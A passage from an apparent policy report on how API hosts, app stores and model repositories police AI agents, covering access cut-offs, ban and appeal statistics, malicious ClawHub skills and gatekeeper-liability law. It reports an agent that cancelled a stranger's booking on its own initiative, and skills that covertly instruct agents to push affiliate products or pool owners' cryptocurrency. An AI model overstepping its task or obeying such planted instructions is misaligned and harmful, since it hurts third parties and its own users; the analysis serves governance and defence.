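Hosts sometimes also withdraw access because of who the customer is. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools in violation of Anthropic's terms. OpenAI had also been testing Claude against its own models, including on prompts about self-harm and defamation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model* reports OpenAI's reply that such comparisons are standard in the industry and help to improve safety. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking a rule that protects Anthropic from competitors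 rather than one that protects the public from agents.

OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, a popular coding tool, mixed the two kinds of reasons more thoroughly. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models on 12 November. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk had admitted under oath that one of them, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but decided not to supply Cursor with any new models during that period.

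Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* reports his estimate that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor would therefore have survived without them. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic said that Anthropic planned to increase computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

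The cut-off never happened. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement adds protections around how customers can use OpenAI's models and their output. It also gives more developers and businesses access to the Astra models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said that it had a new level of responsibility to control how Astra is used.

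OpenAI had some reason to present its decision partly as a matter of safety. It said it uses custom contracts with large partners to make sure an integration is safe at scale, and such a contract does little good if the partner ignores it. But OpenAI did not mention a breach by Cursor itself, or any harmful agent, in its announcement. Eleven weeks' notice would also make little sense if Cursor's agents were an immediate danger.

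Constantin also mentions that, after the cut-off, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by supplying their own API keys at standard prices. Changing who paid OpenAI would not have changed how a misaligned agent behaved. In OpenAI's defence, each of those developers would have been its direct customer, so OpenAI could have cut off one without affecting the rest. Still, the decision looks more like a dispute between rivals than a response to anything an agent did.

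Anthropic acted more abruptly with Windsurf, another coding tool. In June 2025 Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before withdrawing nearly all of its direct capacity for several Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. Neither reason concerns safety, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. OpenAI's purchase later fell through, a different company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude.

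In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw (the program that Bird used) and similar programs on their flat monthly plans. Subscribers could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they paid for what they used. Anthropic explained that it had not designed its subscriptions for such heavy use. Nothing suggests that the change was connected to the cancelled reservation in Melbourne in the same month, and a user who paid the higher price could have run the same agent.

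A company is generally free to choose its customers, and a host may have good reason not to supply a rival. But when a host restricts or ends a developer's access, it should say whether its reason is safety or commercial, because a dangerous agent may have to be stopped within seconds, while a change of owner or pricing almost never justifies a sudden cut-off. If hosts describe commercial decisions as safety measures, deployers will also be slower to believe them when an agent really is dangerous.

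### Bans, appeals and mistakes

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The latest are in the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It published the late-2025 figures in January 2026, and the older ones come from editions it issued in February 2025 and updated that August. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
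|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. A wave of fraudulent accounts could explain most of the bans. But fraudsters would not usually win appeals, so the rise in reversals suggests Anthropic also banned many more people by mistake. It may also have become more willing to admit mistakes.

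The number of wrongful bans is very uncertain. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.37% of the bans in that half-year. If everyone banned had appealed and succeeded at the same rate as those who did appeal, there would have been 1.2 million reversals. That is probably far too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. But the 42,000 figure leaves out innocent people who never appealed and, presumably, some whose appeals were wrongly rejected.

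For comparison, Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that the company, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates. Those appeals include disputes over single posts, which are often close calls, so a much lower approval rate for account bans does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's reviewers are harsher.

Anthropic's totals for banned accounts provide little information about developers, because they combine people who chat with Claude and companies that build on it. They also include bans for signing up from an unsupported country. A banned account may belong to a single student or to a company with 50,000 customers.

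OpenAI's figures are no more helpful here. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for data and reports about child abuse. The company also files an annual report under the EU's Digital Services Act. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the services that report covers, which include ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but not the API. The report also counts warnings as suspensions, so it doesn't show how many people lost access.

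OpenAI has admitted that it mistakenly suspended an unknown number of accounts on 5 June 2026. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that the company restored the affected users and that the incident lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), another monitoring service's record of the same incident, gives the duration as 16 hours and 50 minutes and lists OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, among the affected services. An agent running on one of the suspended accounts would have stopped working even though it had done nothing wrong.

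Not everyone who blamed the error got their account back. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella describes receiving a ban email that same day and then an automated rejection of the appeal. OpenAI's support staff confirmed in the thread that an error had deactivated some accounts, but they told rvarella that the outcome of the review was unchanged and that they could not provide more information. Perhaps the ban was correct and the timing was a coincidence, but an outsider cannot tell, and apparently rvarella could not either.

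Another error seems to have followed three weeks later. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user quotes an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" their account. The user suspected a fault in OpenAI's fraud detection, because others had reported losing their accounts at the same time.

### Notice, reasons, appeal and time to move

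Because hosts must act on uncertain evidence, they will sometimes suspend innocent deployers even if they follow the threshold rule perfectly. Fair procedures reduce the harm these mistakes cause.

A host should notify a developer before restricting or ending access, unless the delay would allow serious harm. A host that has to act immediately can still explain its decision within hours. OpenAI promises less than this, saying in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) only that it "may" notify a user of its decision, with details and reasons. European law sometimes requires hosting services to give reasons, but an API host may not legally count as a hosting service.

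*Reasons* are useful only if they are specific. A deployer needs to know which rule the host thinks it broke, when, and in which requests, so that it can check its own logs. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer in Britain seems to be guessing that the locations of some end users caused the problem, and offers to block those users. If the guess is wrong, blocking them would turn away customers without fixing the problem.

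A host has a decent argument for withholding details in cases of misuse, because a criminal could use them to learn what the detector looks for. That argument is very weak when an agent is misaligned, because the deployer did not want the harm and is often the only party who can narrow the agent's permissions. Withholding the evidence from the deployer makes the same harm more likely to recur.

An *appeal* should go to a person who did not make the original decision and who can see the deployer's explanation. Both large hosts accept appeals. Anthropic's banned users log in with the closed account to reach a form, and members of an organisation on hold can request a review. Anthropic warned on the same page that replies were taking longer than normal. Delay matters to a business that loses money every day while suspended. A host that answers appeals quickly reduces *L*, so it can fairly suspend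 agents on weaker evidence than a host that takes weeks.

Developers have few places to appeal if the host refuses to restore their access. Under the Digital Services Act, independent bodies can hear disputes between users and platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts cases about suspended accounts, but only on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A similar body for model hosts would need permission to see an agent's logs and staff who can understand them.

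*Time to move* matters most to deployers who depend on one model. Rohrer told CodeNewbie that developers were "beholden" to OpenAI's API because the company had never released GPT-3's code. Cursor had 76 days' notice and several other suppliers, while Windsurf had less than five days' notice. For a commercial cut-off, about as much notice as Cursor had seems reasonable, since a deployer has to retest its agents on a new model before it can trust them.

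A host cannot leave a dangerous agent running for 76 days. But it could refuse any request that offers the model a tool for deleting files or sending payments and keep answering the rest, so that the deployer's customers can finish their work and retrieve their records. Anthropic lets people on its consumer plans export their data after a ban, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Deployers need to be able to export their instructions and logs too, which they will also need to find out what went wrong. If the fault is in their own software and they don't find it, it will persist when they move to another host.

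## App stores, agent directories and downloadable models

An API host can stop every agent that depends on an account by closing that account, but a distributor that removes an agent from its catalogue normally stops only new downloads. Installed copies keep running on their owners' computers, and the distributor may have no way to contact those owners.

A distributor also learns less about what agents do. It receives a package, a description and some details about the publisher before launch, and ratings and complaints afterwards. It seldom sees a user's instructions or the model's commands. If Andrew Bird had got OpenClaw from an app store, the store's reviewers could have read the whole program without finding anything about cancelling strangers' reservations, because Claude came up with that during a task. They could have noticed how much access the program had to his accounts and whether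 it asked before using that access. Reviewing packages is therefore better for catching malicious code and excessive permissions than for catching misalignment.

Some distributors have more power than this. Google can disable or delete a harmful app on Android phones through Play Protect, its built-in scanner. OpenAI runs custom GPTs on its own machines, so removing one ends it for everybody. Outside apps that connect to ChatGPT run on their developers' servers, but OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from sending them requests. OpenAI is both a distributor and an API host for custom GPTs and these connected apps.

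### Rules on review, reporting and removal

Apple and Google review apps before listing them, while OpenAI promises much less. Anthropic reviews submissions to its directories of *skills* (folders of instructions and code that an agent can load) and *connectors* (which let Claude use outside services).

| Distributor | Review | Reporting | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | Before listing, and again for updates | Users can report apps to Apple | Apple can reject updates or remove the app |
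| Google Play | Before listing, and again for updates | Users can report apps to Google, and apps that generate content with AI must let users flag it inside the app | Google can suspend the app, and sometimes disable installed copies |
| OpenAI's custom GPTs | OpenAI may reject any GPT | A reporting feature in ChatGPT | At any time, for any reason, without notice |
| Apps connected to ChatGPT | OpenAI may review them but has no obligation to | The service terms describe no channel specifically for apps | OpenAI may remove them but has no obligation to |
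| Anthropic's directories | Initial and ongoing | Developers must accept reports of security flaws from Anthropic and others | Anthropic may remove software that falls below its standards |

Anthropic's checklist for connectors covers how developers split, name and describe their tools, and how their servers behave. A model chooses a tool partly by its name and description, so a tool labelled "free up space" that also empties the backup could lead to the kind of mistake in which the teacher in Lyon lost her photographs.

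OpenAI's wording on apps, "may (but will have no obligation to)", allows the company to act but does not require it to. It can refuse or remove an app without proving that the developer broke a rule. A user who loses money through a bad app cannot easily argue that OpenAI had agreed to check it, especially since OpenAI warns in the same clause that it has not verified outside apps and that people use them at their own risk. Anthropic likewise states that it is "not obligated to monitor" listed software, although it reserves the right to test it at any time.

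The wording has a less obvious advantage in American courts. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman sued Yahoo for failing to take down offensive profiles of her that someone else had posted. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been careless in handling their removal, but not her claim that it had broken a promise to remove them. A distributor therefore gives up some protection if it firmly promises to remove dangerous agents.

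But the clause cannot bind people who never accepted OpenAI's terms, such as the other members of Bird's gym. It also does not change statutory duties. If OpenAI received a valid notice in Europe that a stored GPT was illegal, it would have to deal with the notice whatever its terms say.

### Grok and the "nudify" apps

Apple and Google faced a public test of their rules on harmful apps in early 2026. The apps were not agents and mostly did what their users asked, so the case is poor evidence about misalignment, though it is better evidence of how well two rich companies enforce a rule that is easy to state.

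In January, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and some children in photographs on X. On 9 January, three Democratic senators demanded that Apple and Google remove X and Grok from their stores until X dealt with the violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026). Both apps were still in the stores late that month.

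Apple had been pressing xAI in private. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes Apple's 30 January letter to the senators, which NBC News later obtained. Apple had found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines and demanded a content moderation plan. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After further revisions, it accepted X's changes but warned that it might remove Grok unless xAI made more. It eventually approved a later version of Grok. NBC found that users could still get around some of the new restrictions by rewording their requests.

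Apple's power over updates helped. But Grok generates its images on xAI's servers, so xAI can change them without submitting a new version of the app to Apple. Any agent whose model runs outside the app may likewise behave differently the day after a store approves it.

Grok was also a small part of the problem. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched Google's and Apple's app stores for apps that could undress people and tested them on AI-generated photographs of women. Its *Broken Promises* (January 2026) lists 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Since 38 were in both stores, there were 64 different apps, though the group later described them as more than 100. Google's rules ban apps that claim to undress people. The apps had brought in $117 million, of which the stores take up to 30%. They had been downloaded 705 million times, including by many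 people who only wanted to swap faces for a joke.

Apple and Google acted quickly after the group and CNBC contacted them. Apple said it had removed 28 apps, of which the group could confirm 27, and Google removed 31, a little over half of the listed apps in each store. Some of the others may have complied by then, since Apple gave some developers a chance to fix their apps and at least one developer updated its Android version within a day.

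In April the Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results in Apple's and Google's app stores for seven search terms, such as "nudify" and "face swap". According to its report, *Dangerous by Design*, 18 of the 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google's could digitally undress people. Both stores had also run advertisements for such apps. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven. The group chose apps differently in each of its tests, so the numbers do not show whether the problem had shrunk, but the stores were clearly still relying on outsiders to find apps that appeared in a simple search for "undress".

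In one of the April cases, Grok's own app now refused to undress the women in the test photographs, but an app called Uncensored AI, which sent users' photographs to xAI, produced a topless image. Its developer in Tokyo said he had not known that Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings. Apple could have removed that one app, while xAI, as the API host, could have refused such requests from every app that used its model.

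### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

OpenClaw has its own directory, ClawHub, where people publish skills for the program. In late January 2026 the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 335 of these contained instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which led to a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. To publish a skill, a person needed only a GitHub account at least a week old.

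Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February the security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings. The skills stole keys to AI models, among other things, so an API host's first sign of a malicious skill might be strange traffic on an honest customer's account.

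This was misuse because the publishers meant to cause harm, although the people whose agents loaded the skills had done nothing wrong. ClawHub's response therefore shows how a directory handles dishonest publishers, but it shows little about how one would handle a misaligned agent from an honest publisher.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, responded within days by adding a way to report skills. ClawHub hides a skill by default after more than three different users report it, and each user can have up to 20 active reports. Under these limits, hiding 1,184 skills would take at least 237 people, all of whom would have to recognise malware. Four people could also hide a competitor's legitimate skill by falsely reporting it.

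OpenClaw announced a bigger change, automatic scanning, on 7 February, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. Every new skill goes to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, which compares it with known threats and has an AI model summarise what the code does. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills daily in case they change. OpenClaw admitted that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain no malware and still instruct an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful.

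Later studies found fewer malicious skills as a share of the directory, but still plenty of them:

| When | What researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2026 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 malicious |
| Published March 2026 | Seven directories | 400 malicious skills, 262 of them previously undisclosed and in three directories that already scanned for malware |
| 20 April 2026 | 66,157 skills on ClawHub | 627 malicious |
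| February–May 2026 | Skills that ClawHub had not blocked | Five malicious |

The March figures come from *MalSkills* (2026) and the April ones from *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026). The fall from about 12% to 0.9% on ClawHub is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the researchers used different detectors and the directory had grown 23-fold. False alarms were also common. Reviewers cleared 220 of the 620 skills that the *MalSkills* detector flagged.

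By 15 July only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable in ClawHub's records, and all 23 carried a warning label. Removal evidently works in the end, though the records do not show how long each skill stayed up. One skill, omnicogg, could still be downloaded in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly exposed it in March. Its publisher had padded a file with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, making it too large for many scanners to process. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported omnicogg and four other skills to ClawHub, which deleted them and banned the accounts.

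Two of the five skills caused harm through the agents' actions rather than through malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's website before every answer, then recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, so even a perfect review of the skill would not have covered what the agent later recommended. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to help its operator profit from launching a new token. A directory is unlikely to see such behaviour unless users report it.

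Deleting a skill does not always end the attack. Unit 42 describes some early skills that scheduled a task on the victim's computer, and the task kept contacting the attackers after the owner removed the skill. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that publishers also bring skills back under new names or accounts. A directory therefore needs to ban the publisher, look for copies and warn people who installed the skill that they may have to clean their computers and replace their keys.

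### European duties on stores

The EU's Digital Services Act has extra rules for platforms on which consumers can make contracts with *traders*, meaning people or companies acting for business purposes. Under Article 30, a store must obtain a trader's name, address, contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any company registration number before letting it sell to people in the EU. The trader must also promise to offer only products and services that comply with EU law. The store must make its best efforts to check that the information is reliable, and suspend any trader that does not correct mistakes in it.

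These checks would have hindered the twelve ClawHub accounts, which nobody could tell apart from those of honest newcomers. But ClawHub might not have had to make them. The rules exempt most companies with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of no more than €10 million, and a hobbyist who gives skills away may not count as a trader. Criminals can also register with stolen identities.

Article 32 is more useful after something has gone wrong. A store that learns that a trader has sold an illegal product or service must tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months that it was illegal, who the trader is and how to seek redress. If the store doesn't have contact details for all of them, it must publish this information. The duty covers only buyers, so a store that had sold Bird his agent would have had to warn Bird, at most, and not the member whose booking the agent cancelled.

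The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, also have to assess and reduce systemic risks every year and pay for independent audits. The European Commission designated Apple's App Store and Google Play in 2023, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors, so undressing apps are a concern. In October 2025 the Commission asked both companies how they dealt with such apps, three months before the Tech Transparency Project counted dozens of them. A store that kept recommending agents with the same dangerous flaw might also have to change how it ranks them.

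### The American casino cases

Distributors have a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than API hosts, because other people wrote the apps they list. The most important challenge to that protection concerns their role in payments. In three related lawsuits, players argue that Apple, Google and Meta took part in illegal gambling by supporting casino-style apps. The players buy virtual chips with real money but can never cash them out, and one estimates that he spent $220,000. The companies require developers to use their payment systems and take 30% of each purchase.

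The federal trial court in San Jose first divided the companies' conduct into three parts. It held that Section 230 protected them for promoting the apps and for helping developers increase their revenue, but not for processing payments. It confirmed the point about payments in *In re: Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025), an order of 30 September 2025 that covers all three lawsuits. Its test has two steps:

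- *Where does the duty come from?* A ban on processing gambling payments applies equally to PayPal, which publishes nothing, so it does not treat the stores as publishers.
- *Would the duty force the stores to monitor other people's content?* It would not, because they could stop processing payments and let developers use an outside company.

The second step is rather generous to the players, since the companies could lose billions of dollars by giving up payments. The court answered that monitoring must be the only way to comply, not just the most profitable one.

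A store that loses immunity can still avoid liability. The court dismissed the claims under California law because the state's courts refuse to settle gambling disputes. It also held that several other states let players recover money only from a "winner", and that a store is not one, because it earns the same commission whatever the slot machine shows.

The court allowed an immediate appeal of the order. The companies filed opening briefs in April 2026, and the players responded in July. EPIC's *In re: Casino-Style Games Litigation*, a case page from a privacy group that supports the players, listed no decision as of September. An earlier appeal failed in 2024 for procedural reasons, so no appeals court has yet ruled on whether processing payments falls outside Section 230. The companies argue that brokering these sales is part of publishing and that the claims would require them to monitor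 apps, according to EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026).

Google has since had more success in a fraud case. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by people who accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while it carried cryptocurrency scams. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs file a revised complaint.

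If the casino ruling survives, a directory that handles payments for agents will be more exposed to liability than a free one like ClawHub. But the players in the casino case could rely on laws that forbid taking part in gambling. Someone harmed by a misaligned agent would need a law that made the payment for that agent wrongful, and selling a booking assistant is legal.

### Models that anyone can download

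Repositories such as Hugging Face distribute models rather than finished agents. Whoever downloads an open-weight model can run it without an API host.

In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face, which, Gorwa and Veale recount, had no content policy for such a case. He had trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the 4chan message board, then used it to post there over 30,000 times. After three days, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested keeping the model online with more warnings, but without the features that let people try it on the site or deploy it with one click. Staff eventually blocked access altogether, though anyone who had already downloaded the model kept a working copy. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and a researcher building a hate speech detector might well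 have wanted this one.

Gorwa and Veale also studied GitHub and Civitai. GitHub had to decide how to treat hacking tools that both defenders and attackers use. Civitai is a marketplace for image models, where users were making sexual images of real people without their consent. Gorwa and Veale identified several ways repositories have responded, but all have weaknesses when applied to agents.

*Gating* requires people to request access before they download a model. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require visitors to log in, share contact details and accept conditions, and can approve each person manually. This creates a record of who received the model, but anyone approved can pass the files to others. *Licences* can forbid particular uses. The licence for BLOOM, a large open model released in 2022, lists banned uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits.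 Somebody still has to discover a breach and go to court, and a ban on harmful purposes may not cover misalignment. *Scanning* catches malware hidden in a model's files. VirusTotal checks files on Hugging Face against its records of known threats, but this cannot show how the model would behave, such as whether it would cancel a stranger's booking.

Takedown rules have become stricter since Gorwa and Veale wrote. In 2024 GitHub banned projects designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. These rules cover models and tools with an obvious harmful purpose. A general-purpose model that sometimes breaks through access controls has no such purpose, and removing it from a repository would also take it away from many people who use it safely.

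If someone discovered such a fault, the repository could add a warning and a corrected version to the model's page, but neither would change the copies already in use.

### What a cloud company can still do

Large open-weight models run on expensive chips, which most people rent. How much control the rental company has depends on the service it sells.

Some cloud companies run open-weight models themselves and offer them to customers through an API, which makes them API hosts in the full sense. They may also have an option that a reseller of Claude lacks, because an open licence often allows them to fix a fault by retraining the model, without waiting for its maker.

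Other customers rent a bare machine and install the model on it. The cloud company has the customer's account and payment details, and can measure how much computing the machine uses and where it sends traffic. It does not ordinarily read the model's input or output, so it cannot stop individual dangerous commands. But it can block the machine's connection to a particular victim, cut the machine off from the internet or shut it down. Before doing so, it can also save a copy of the disk, which may be the only record of what the agent did.

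Suppose an agent on a rented machine starts breaking into a hospital's computers. The hospital's logs contain the machine's internet address, public records show which cloud company owns that address, and the company can match the address and time to a customer. Finding an API host can be harder, because the commands its model writes reach the victim from the deployer's computer. The hospital's search would fail to identify the cloud company if the agent program ran on somebody's laptop, as OpenClaw often does, and only the model ran in the cloud.

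The Digital Services Act's definition of hosting fits renting out machines that store customers' data much better than it fits answering API requests. A European hospital could therefore send the cloud company a formal notice, and the company would risk losing its exemption from liability if it ignored clear evidence of a break-in.

The customer could respond by copying the model to another company's machines. If the model is small enough to run on a laptop, the customer may not need a cloud company.

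## How strict the duty should be

A legal duty on hosts could do little about a customer who runs a model on a laptop, but most agents still depend on a company that could cut them off. Long before AI agents existed, lawyers and economists were debating when such companies should be liable for other people's wrongs. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold someone liable for a wrong they did not commit but might have prevented. The standard examples of *gatekeepers* are lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud.

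### The case for a duty

The case for making hosts police agents has four premises: victims often cannot recover anything from the deployer, a small number of hosts can step in, hosts earn money from the agents, and hosts will do too little unless the law pushes them.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people and companies *judgment proof* if they cannot fully pay what a court says they owe. This affects prevention as well as compensation, because someone who cannot lose more than they own has too little reason to be careful. Suppose the small company in Lyon has assets of €50,000, and its agent has a 10% chance of causing €500,000 of damage. A confirmation step costing €10,000 would cut that chance to 4%, preventing €30,000 of expected damage, three times its cost. But the company can lose only its €50,000, so the step would reduce its own expected loss by just €3,000,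 and it will probably not add it.

Other deployers could pay but can't be found. Economists have often treated inability to pay and inability to be found as one problem, but *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates them. The two problems need different remedies. Insurance would help the Lyon company's victims, but it would not have helped Scott Shambaugh find out who was running the agent that attacked him. An identity check might have helped him, but it would not compensate victims when the deployer can't pay.

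A government could also deal with poor deployers directly, by requiring them to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can make people more careful but can also shut out those with few assets. They might exclude someone like Andrew Bird, who was running a free program at home. He could be traced and could presumably pay for a pilates class, so the premise that deployers are untraceable or unable to pay does not support a duty in his case.

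It is easier to show that hosts can step in. Almost all the agents in the 2025 index rely on three companies' models, and an API host can refuse any request. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) makes a similar argument about computer viruses. Virus writers are hard to trace and can rarely pay for the damage, while internet providers control the connections through which viruses spread. The paper's test for this kind of liability is whether the company can influence the wrongdoer more effectively than the state can. An API host passes easily because it can block an agent's command before the agent's software receives it, which no police force can do.

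Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from others' misconduct. But an API host that charges by the amount of text earns a little from each harmful step, and Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that judges and lawmakers have overlooked platforms' financial incentives to allow bad actors. Still, the host's fee for one cancelled reservation is a fraction of a cent, and a notorious incident could cost it far more in lost business.

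Lichtman and Posner give a better reason why profit matters. Even a company that cannot prevent a harm should arguably bear some of the cost, because it will then raise its price and people will use the product less. If agents caused $2 million of unavoidable harm in every billion requests, the price of a request would rise by 0.2 cents. Users who valued the agent at less than its full cost would stop using it.

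The hardest premise to prove is that hosts will do too little on their own. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, mostly without any law requiring it to. Internet providers also developed informal rules against malware while they were largely immune from liability. The premise is more convincing for misalignment than for misuse, because fraud and hacking hurt the host too, while a misaligned agent that loses a stranger's booking barely affects it.

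### When contracts could do the work

Lichtman and Posner do not think every company with some control over a wrongdoer should be liable. Their example is a retailer and the driver of its delivery van. If victims can find the driver, the driver can pay, and the two can bargain cheaply, it hardly matters which of them the law holds responsible. A driver who bears the risk will demand higher wages or a promise of reimbursement, so both will want the cheapest precautions, such as a daily inspection of the van.

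By the same reasoning, the law might leave OpenAI out of a claim over HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot is easy to find and can pay substantial damages, so it has good reason to demand a safer model. The argument doesn't work for the company in Lyon, which had to accept the host's standard terms and could not pay for a serious accident. Lichtman and Posner warn that a retailer can limit what victims recover by leaving liability with a penniless driver, and a host does the same when it leaves all the liability with a penniless startup.

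In a related result, Pommey (2026) uses a mathematical model of a risky firm to show that the division of penalties among the people responsible matters when some of them cannot pay, although economists normally expect it to make no difference. A legislator therefore cannot assume that hosts and deployers will correct a badly placed duty by contract.

### Kraakman's four conditions

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies Kraakman's four proposed conditions for gatekeeper liability to the internet. Model hosts meet some of these conditions better in cases of misuse and others better in cases of misalignment.

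| Condition | A customer who misuses a model | A misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct | Often met, because criminals hide or have no money | Nobody intends the harm, so penalties can only encourage more care |
| Gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own | Partly met, because misuse also hurts hosts | More clearly met, because many victims are strangers to the host |
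| Gatekeepers can and will stop misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's preferences and alternatives | Doubtful, because the wrongdoer can use another model | More likely, because most deployers want the fault corrected |
| The law can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost | Realistic for crimes with recognisable patterns | Difficult when the action looks like ordinary business |

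Spier and Van Loo consider automated monitoring feasible for platforms, which supports a duty under the last condition. For API hosts, though, the main problem with detection may be false alarms rather than computing expense. Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties, which here would include a suspended deployer's customers.

Zittrain describes three roles from Kraakman's work. A *bouncer* turns away people who seem bad by some simple standard, a *chaperone* knows clients well enough to watch and influence them, and a *whistleblower* alerts the authorities. An API host sees nearly as much of its customers' activity as a chaperone would but may know as little about them as a bouncer, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles. A duty that assumes the host knows each client as well as an accountant would is unrealistic for a company with millions of customers.

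Gatekeeper theory also assumes that the misconduct comes mainly from someone other than the gatekeeper. This is true of a cloud company that resells Claude, but less true of Anthropic, which made Claude, because Claude itself came up with the idea of cancelling a stranger's reservation. Similarly, an accountant who had suggested the fraud would be more than a gatekeeper. The theory therefore probably understates what a host owes when it made the misaligned model.

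### Objections to a strict duty

Hosts that face liability may cut off lawful customers to be safe. Hamdani argued in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that internet providers' interests differ from their users', so full liability would lead to excessive censorship. Suppose a host makes $200 a year from a charity's agent, and liability would add $500 to its expected costs. The host would drop the charity even if the agent were worth $20,000 a year to the people it helps.

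Lichtman and Posner reply that the host could raise its price, and that the real difficulty arises when the benefits go to people who don't pay. The charity in this example might be unable to afford another $300 because it helps people for free. Lichtman and Posner still wouldn't relax the duty, just as nobody suggests exempting a restaurant from the health code because it brings customers to neighbouring shops. They would rather subsidise customers who might otherwise drop out. That is sound in theory, but no government seems to be offering such a subsidy for agents, so over-removal remains a good reason not to make hosts liable for everything their customers do.

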